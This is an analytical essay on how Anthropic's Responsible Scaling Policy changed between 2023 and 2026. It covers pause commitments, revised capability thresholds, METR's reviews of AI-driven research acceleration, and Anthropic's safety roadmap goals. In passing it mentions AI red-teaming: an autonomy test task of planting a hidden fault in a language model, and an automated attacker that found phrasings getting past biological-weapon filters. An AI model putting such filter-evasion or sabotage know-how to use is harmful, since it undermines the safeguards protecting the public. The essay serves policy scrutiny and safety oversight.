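Jiang and colleagues had over a thousand firms, enough to measure how often targets disappear, while METR's list had only twelve safety frameworks. If AI companies dropped targets at the same rate, about four of the twelve would do so, and one company more or less would change the result a good deal. Researchers therefore have to read the documents closely and reconstruct individual decisions, as Vaughan did, and will learn more about how thresholds move than about how often. But with so few companies, outsiders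 can follow every revision, so a major AI company would find it much harder than an ordinary manufacturer to drop a headline promise unnoticed. Zhu's count of silent changes suggests that smaller changes still go unnoticed.

Railroads and airlines have enough accidents to calculate a rate and see whether it is improving. AI companies mostly have test results and minor incidents, and must judge what these imply about a disaster that hasn't happened. This is closer to the position NASA was in than to that of the railroads. The airline findings also apply to AI companies only if their managers believe an accident could destroy the company.

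People broadly agree on what counts as a destroyed aircraft or a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a computer can count queries exactly, but there is no such agreement on what counts as significant help with a weapon. An AI company can therefore keep its threshold and interpret unclear results in its own favour, so few dropped thresholds would be weak evidence that companies were keeping their promises.

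AI products also change much faster. The shuttle flew with broadly the same booster joint each time, so engineers could learn something about the next flight from damage on the last one. A new AI model may have abilities that the previous one lacked, so a run of safe releases is even less reassuring than a run of safe flights. But rapid change also gives AI companies a better excuse for revising their goals, because a biology test can soon become too easy for new models, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide was the same in 2020 as when firms set their targets.

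## Company documents: Anthropic's pause commitment, from adoption to removal

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop making its models more capable whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, after three other versions of the policy. Anthropic has kept every version online, so readers can trace a rule from one version to the next and see what happened just before it changed.

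### Version 1.0: safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each ASL paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model would directly cause, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

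| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obviously harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2, in Anthropic's judgement) | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, security against opportunistic thieves |
| 3 | Much greater help to an attacker than search engines and textbooks give, or early signs of operating independently | Security that criminals are unlikely to beat; release only after experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help |
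| 4 and above | To be defined before Anthropic trained a level 3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic had to have level 3 security in place before training a level 3 model, because a thief could misuse the model even if the company never released it. The other level 3 safeguards had to be ready before anyone inside or outside the company used the model. If Anthropic developed models faster than the safeguards they required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

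To pause in time, a company has to know when a model is approaching a threshold. Anthropic planned to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It also wanted the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that danger begins at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units wouldn't trigger them, and its next test would come at 396 units. It would trigger that test while still about a third below the danger point. If the tests triggered only at 600 units, a model could pass at 599 and reach almost 2,400 before the next test.

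If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training while staff checked whether the test was too cautious. If the test was too cautious, they could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training stayed stopped until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. The policy therefore let Anthropic replace a test that a model had just triggered, and outsiders would have had to trust Anthropic's judgement that the test was too cautious.

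The test for autonomy was unusually exact. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden fault in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This was deliberately cautious, since a model that succeeds in only a tenth of its attempts at a task has a 65% chance of passing it.

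Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In Cyert and March's terms, it would hold slack for safety, so that a pause wouldn't threaten the company's survival. Version 3.0 does not include this promise.

When Anthropic measured how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially after consulting governments.

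In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the UK government, Anthropic said it expected the pause commitment to give its researchers a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would unlock further scaling. It also expected that if other companies adopted the same standard, competition would push all of them to solve such problems faster.

### October 2024: four shortfalls and version 2.0

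After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls.

| Rule in version 1.0 | What Anthropic had done | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Finished one round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Use the listed autonomy tasks, or arguably amend the policy first | Replaced the tasks without an amendment | Stopped fixing particular tests in the policy |
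| Test with the best known techniques | Left out basic ones in some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| Keep a sixfold margin | Didn't design the tests in one area to establish it | Replaced the margin with informal forecasts |

Anthropic judged that none of these four cases had posed more than a minimal risk. In three of them, it moved the rule towards what it had already done. In the fourth, the missing techniques, it mainly tried to bring its practice up to the rule. A company following the Cyert and March rule would behave like this after small failures, but so might one that had learned from a year's experience that its first draft was clumsy.

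The longer testing interval is fairly easy to defend. A three-day delay in one round doesn't justify adding three months, but Anthropic also said that the old schedule had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of better testing, which is a good reason on its own. Anthropic also kept the rule that triggers testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a much bigger model would still be tested promptly. The main drawback is that improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompts, can build up for twice as long before anyone checks them.

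Dropping the margin was a bigger loss, because it was meant to stop a model from passing the danger point between two tests, and that could still happen. Anthropic's reason was that nobody can yet measure such a margin with any confidence. That is probably true, and a rule nobody can follow offers no protection. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would instead forecast informally how much a model might improve before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase, but didn't have to.

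Anthropic also downgraded the autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but no longer automatically required level 3 safeguards. It said it no longer thought abilities at that level were dangerous enough to need them. This is the kind of reason that should lead a company to revise a threshold as it learns, but the changelog contains no evidence for the new view.

A model that needed level 3 safeguards no longer triggered an immediate pause either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network, if these gave the same assurance as the full safeguards. If no interim measure worked, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would still pause the training of any model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place. Version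 2.0 therefore kept the pause commitment but gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a pause.

One change made the policy stricter, which counts against reading the whole revision as a drift toward looser rules. Under version 1.0, a model that triggered none of the chosen tests could go ahead. Under the revised policy, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

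Williams and Freund point out that version 2.0 replaced the narrow emergency exception with a much broader adjustment clause, in a footnote. This was the change that mattered most later. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then also have to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0 but doesn't mention this one. By Zhu's standard, the change looks like a silent weakening, and because the changelog gives no reason for it, outsiders can't judge whether the reason was a good one.

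### May 2025: level 3 arrives and some insiders drop out

In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before it reached the one below. It said that dangerous abilities don't emerge in clear groups, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly help state weapons programmes. But as Williams and Freund note, it never clearly defined the level 4 safeguards meant to follow level 3.

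Two months later, Anthropic put level 3 safeguards in place for the first time. This is the best evidence that the policy changed what the company did. Under pressure to launch, Anthropic treated unclear biology results as a reason to apply the safeguards, and accepted filters that sometimes block legitimate customers.

Earlier that month, on 14 May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which changed a footnote about which attackers level 3 security had to stop. Version 2.0 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

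This change was larger than it sounds because Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it temporarily, regardless of skill. Level 3 security still had to stop an employee without such access, such as a receptionist, from stealing the model, but it no longer had to stop an engineer who worked with the model.

Anthropic's main worry at level 3 was that large numbers of people would get biological or chemical help from an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a phrasing that defeats the filters than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. The weak point in this argument is that a single engineer who stole the weights and put them online would give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

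The amendment does poorly on timing, since Anthropic loosened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic cited no new evidence and could have given the same reason in October 2024, when it wrote the earlier footnote. The amendment does well on disclosure, because Anthropic quoted the old wording beside the new and published a marked-up copy, although it called the revision "minor".

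Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has since said that staff understood this standard differently. Some thought level 3 security should stop even technical employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available, while others had always assumed a less strict standard. He didn't give this as the reason for version 2.2. But if the stricter reading was unachievable, the amendment may have matched the rule to what the security team could build, and the argument about danger may have been secondary. Critics of the policy draw a similar conclusion about its history in general. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes the complaint that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

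### Version 3.0: what Anthropic will do alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. For each capability threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks every leading developer should adopt to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

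For ordinary chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to its recommendations for the industry. It will keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 safeguards, and expects these to meet its industry recommendation. The gap is much wider for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For these, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal the model and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it. Anthropic itself promises to run research projects on better security, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models and filters, and publish the results. Protection against the insiders whom Anthropic removed from level 3 security in 2025 has therefore returned only as a recommendation, and at a higher level of danger.

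Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with three promises that depend on what its rivals do. The two that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | A strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, while it believes that it has a significant lead |
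| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety overall | Yes |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise about being ahead closely resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong's race model, who can choose complete safety once the lead is large enough. But none of the three promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic doesn't think this situation has arisen yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

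Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two rules might often lead to the same result. But Anthropic expects to be uncertain in many cases, and uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in force instead of the strong ones.

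The new policy is stricter in other ways. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In the report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. For highly capable models, an outside reviewer must examine any report with major redactions. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place. They also found that the company had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and dropped its references to cyberattacks, without explaining why.

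### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic began its explanation with what it thought the policy had achieved. Having to meet the level 3 standard had led it to develop better filters, and the standard had proved affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had later required large developers to publish such documents. The claim about filters is the most convincing, since the staff who built them know why they did so. The claim about other companies is harder to check, because governments were also pressing them to publish frameworks.

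The company then gave three reasons why the old policy could no longer work. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so crossing one didn't persuade anybody outside the company that the danger was real. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company probably couldn't meet the requirements at higher levels, particularly security against the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have written level 4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

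In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is coherent, and the race models give it some support. In Gan's calibration, for example, rivals slow down only partway when one lab holds back. But the argument depends on the assumption that Anthropic's presence at the front makes the world safer, which a company in its position would be inclined to believe anyway.

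None of these reasons is that the danger turned out to be smaller. Anthropic is accepting that it may have to run more risk than it once said it would, and to its credit says so fairly openly. Only some of the reasons rest on new evidence. Anthropic learned after 2023 that its tests gave unclear answers and that governments were slow to act. But it says it already expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, and had hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. It also already knew about competition, which the first version mentioned in a footnote.

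The rewrite also fits poorly with Selten's theory, in which a company that can't meet all its goals lowers one of them by a single step. Anthropic changed nearly everything at once, before reaching the level it expected to be unable to meet.

### Was the commitment ever unconditional?

Karnofsky defends the change partly by arguing that Anthropic never really bound itself. He says it could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. Williams and Freund partly agree. They call the commitment conditional because of the adjustment clause, and they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

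This describes version 2.0 better than version 1.0. In September 2023, the only exception was for something like a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards wouldn't have qualified. Anthropic also ruled out the argument that its own models were acceptable because other companies' models were dangerous too. It could amend the policy with its board's approval, but it told readers to expect mostly small changes, such as a new level or a modified test. The commitment always depended on Anthropic not rewriting it, but for the first thirteen months, until version 2.0, it hardly depended on what rivals did.

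Version 3.0 allows more than even the broader clause did. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic could previously lower its safeguards only after another developer had reached a threshold or was about to. It can now lower them even if it would be the first to reach the threshold.

Employees' statements made the promise sound even firmer. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who told a critic in an online discussion that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger replies that he was describing what the conditions were and never said that they couldn't change. Drake Thomas, another employee,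 agrees that Hubinger's comment is a poor example, but says that the company's early text and many of its employees, himself included, gave a much more "ironclad" impression than they should have, and that this deserves criticism.

### Broken promise or honest correction

Few people in this dispute want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy and should now be held accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of breaking its word on the day of a launch, but argues that people had relied on the promise.

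Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, lists what Anthropic may have gained from people believing its commitments. Its staff used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than earlier talk that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI. He doubts that the policy made regulation less likely, because its aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

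If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, this resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. People took jobs or held back criticism because they expected Anthropic to keep its promise, and they had already done so by the time it reconsidered. Anthropic may have made the promise sincerely in 2023 and still have found in 2026 that the disadvantages of keeping it outweighed the benefits.

Karnofsky replies that binding promises about AI are very hard to get right, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which a company will have to keep them. He would like people to judge each revision on its merits and not assume that any loosening is a betrayal. He also thinks the old policy did harm, because it gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold with burdensome consequences. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think staff made unreasonable judgements.

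This is the strongest part of his case, since a company has little to gain from admitting it. A threshold that distorts the tests may be worse than no threshold. But the pressure arises because crossing a threshold has a burdensome consequence and the company grades its own models. Anthropic could instead have addressed it by giving outsiders the final say on whether a model had crossed one. Karnofsky does want outsiders to review the risk reports regularly as soon as possible, and the first review was under way when he wrote. But he didn't want Anthropic to bind itself to such reviews until its models were far more capable. Suitable reviewers are hard to find, and the company would struggle to answer an unreasonable review in public because the details are confidential.

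He also expects public goals to motivate staff better if they are ambitious but achievable. The filters fit that description, but security against the best-resourced states did not, and preparing for it had produced little urgency. Mowshowitz doubts that embarrassment over a missed goal will be as strong a motive as the threat of having to stop. He also thinks Karnofsky misunderstands the anger over the change. In Mowshowitz's view, such anger was the only thing that had ever enforced the policy, and a company's next promise is less credible if nobody minds when it revises this one.

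Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would leave it behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the adjustment clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to exaggerate how little risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment openly and add new forms of disclosure, which they think was the best option. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really regards this as a problem that no company can solve alone.

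Removing a fixed limit also has a drawback. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The hypothetical company whose limit rose by a tenth with each release had the same problem. Risk reports could help if each one compared the current risk with the risk in the first report, but Anthropic requires only a review of changes since the last report.

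### Motives

Anthropic's own board has decided whether to approve each revision since version 2.0. The published texts do not record what the board asked or whether the Trust objected.

The timing of version 3.0 is more informative, but it supports two readings. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its lower threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, so Anthropic appears to have dropped a limit as its models approached it. Yet Thomas, in Mowshowitz's article, says that many staff had access to early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025, which suggests that the company changed its mind gradually rather than to avoid the threshold at the last minute. That account would also mean that Anthropic was still telling the public in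 version 2.2, four months after those discussions began, that it would pause training if its security wasn't ready.

The people who made the change give different reasons for it. In its announcement, Anthropic lists the political climate as one of three main reasons. Karnofsky says that the lack of regulation was already known and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. Both accounts can be true, since a board may approve a proposal for reasons its author doesn't share. To find out which reasons were decisive, an outsider would need the drafts, the forecasts of when models would cross each threshold, and the security team's estimates of what it could build.

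Anthropic's later conduct may be better evidence of whether competition was the real obstacle. If it was, Anthropic should become stricter once it is well ahead, since it has promised to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. By April 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead already. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will catch up soon, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does.

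## Company documents: Anthropic's thresholds and published goals after February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains two promises to delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses that term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, so the wording of the threshold determines when the promises apply. Anthropic changed that wording in April 2026 and again in July. In November it announced that it had met the threshold.

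### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic chose to test only for AI research at first, because AI is probably strongest there and faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. It would consider the threshold crossed when a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured against the pace of 2018 to 2024.

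Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the speed at which AI improves. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic explained that it meant the latter, a much higher bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 27, or three years' worth of improvement in one year.

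The researchers themselves would have to speed up even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, guesses that it now takes about ten times as much, because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. Under the reading that Anthropic rejected in April, doubling their productivity would have been enough.

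Anthropic said publicly that this clarification didn't significantly change the policy's substance, although its changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the definition. It revised the definition again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI to improve at twice the normal rate, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

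Under this definition, AI could do most of the research without triggering the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI keeps it unchanged. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but Anthropic wouldn't count this because it is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a danger that comes from speed. A separate threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the company's work, which they could do however fast research is progressing.

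The new baseline is more open to argument. The old one was the period from 2018 to 2024, but now any later period can set the baseline if AI contributed little to it. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025. Suppose, hypothetically, that the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.5 because of such factors and then to 2 because of AI. The pace would be double the original, but only a third above the baseline if the period at 1.5 had lasted long enough to become the baseline. However, the word "expects" makes the threshold easier to meet, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for the results.

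### The February survey

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told staff on the form that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out.

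Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic wrote to those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, following up only on inconvenient answers can bias a survey, because the other participants don't get the same chance to reconsider.

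The survey also focused on the wrong danger. AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing any entry-level researchers if it ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction of research.

In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Its own tests supported this, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and measures that could show an acceleration earlier, such as the efficiency of new algorithms over time.

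### The August report and METR's estimate of 1.97

By August, Anthropic was using indicators of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

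METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but readers could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

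On the same day, METR published a broader investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results, all measured against the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

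| Calculation | Rate of progress since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. These figures can't settle whether Anthropic had passed the threshold of two, but they make it hard to argue that it was nowhere near. Cotra concluded from them that Anthropic had already crossed it.

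Outsiders can't repeat most of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be true, since rivals could learn from evidence about how a company doubled its pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggested having outside evaluators inside companies to get around this kind of secrecy. METR's conclusions are public, but people have to trust its judgement about the evidence behind them.

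### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

Anthropic used the paperwork for its share offering to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that paperwork. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

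Acting on a forecast is sensible here because test scores show how fast research was going while a model was in development, and a company that waits for them may already be using much stronger AI. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast than a test. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts, among other material.

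The announcement also fits Karnofsky's argument that burdensome thresholds discourage staff from admitting that a model has crossed one. Crossing a threshold could have meant stopping training under the old policy but not under the new one, and Anthropic announced the crossing without waiting for proof. But Anthropic may also have been responding to METR's estimate, published five days earlier, or to the lawsuits a company can face if it misleads investors about a material risk.

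Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to finish its "moonshot" projects, which explore unusually strong security against the best-resourced attackers. It must also keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, check its models' behaviour systematically, and become better at breaking its own filters than the outside testers it pays. It has to publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert. None of these duties requires it to stop training, and its promises to delay still depend on what its rivals do.

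It is unclear whether all the duties have begun. On 9 November, a day before the announcement, Anthropic said it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Under the policy, a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold, but what Anthropic has concluded is that its rate of progress does. On a literal reading, there may still be no highly capable model, so the compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports may not yet apply. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

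### Other changes to the policy

In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | Significant help | Enough to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
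| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not given | The best AI models of 2023 |

The change makes the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. A model that helps make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 can now cross it, but a model that saves an expert team a year's work may not if the team still needs its expert. The fixed baseline, like the one Plover's maker chose, is an improvement. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern" and kept the planned safeguards the same. It gave no new evidence in the changelog, and its public list of safety goals still described the old threshold in October.

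Two smaller revisions changed who can check Anthropic's judgements. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. It argues that some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows. Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, so the change weakens this check.

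Some of the revisions between April and July tightened requirements and others loosened them. Anthropic published the old versions and marked-up copies of most of the changes. By the tests for telling learning from drift, this record is better than the one for the 2025 change to level 3 security, although Anthropic again revised a threshold shortly before it had to report whether it had met that threshold.

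### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public, non-binding list of safety goals. Anthropic hopes it will work as a "forcing function", meaning a public deadline that makes departments cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. The company has promised to report whether it meets each goal and to set new goals whenever it does. *Previous goals* preserves the original wording of goals Anthropic has finished or changed.

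| Goal | First target | Position on 19 October 2026 | New dated goal in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three moonshot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April | Deadlines for two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March | None |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | None |
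| Build a way to verify which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Met | None |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July | Two proposals, due 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Changed on 10 July, retired partly met on 19 October | None |
| Beat outsiders at breaking its own filters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 | None |
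| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open | |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open | |
| Make broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added | |

Anthropic's clearest success was on its goal of breaking its own filters, which it met almost three months early. For years it has paid outsiders to find phrasings that get past its filters against biological weapons. It built an automated attacker and compared it with the best human entry on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking one or two days where the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the test closely matched the goal it had set in February. The result implies that the filters had weaknesses human attackers had missed,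 so a filter that survives a public contest may still be far from secure against a well-equipped attacker.

Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed its plan for a secure research environment by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also begun to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. This was closer to Selten's theory than the rewrite of the whole policy was, because Anthropic kept one goal and relaxed another. When it later called the project broadly achieved, it said it had not focused on matching physical security, which had been part of the original description.

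Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how its models should think and behave. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against this document, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a good reason to stop routine checks, but not to stop testing its arguments about the models' behaviour, which Anthropic admitted it had done less thoroughly than it intended. Anthropic could have set a new deadline for that testing. Instead, it retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date, while it considered what would work better.

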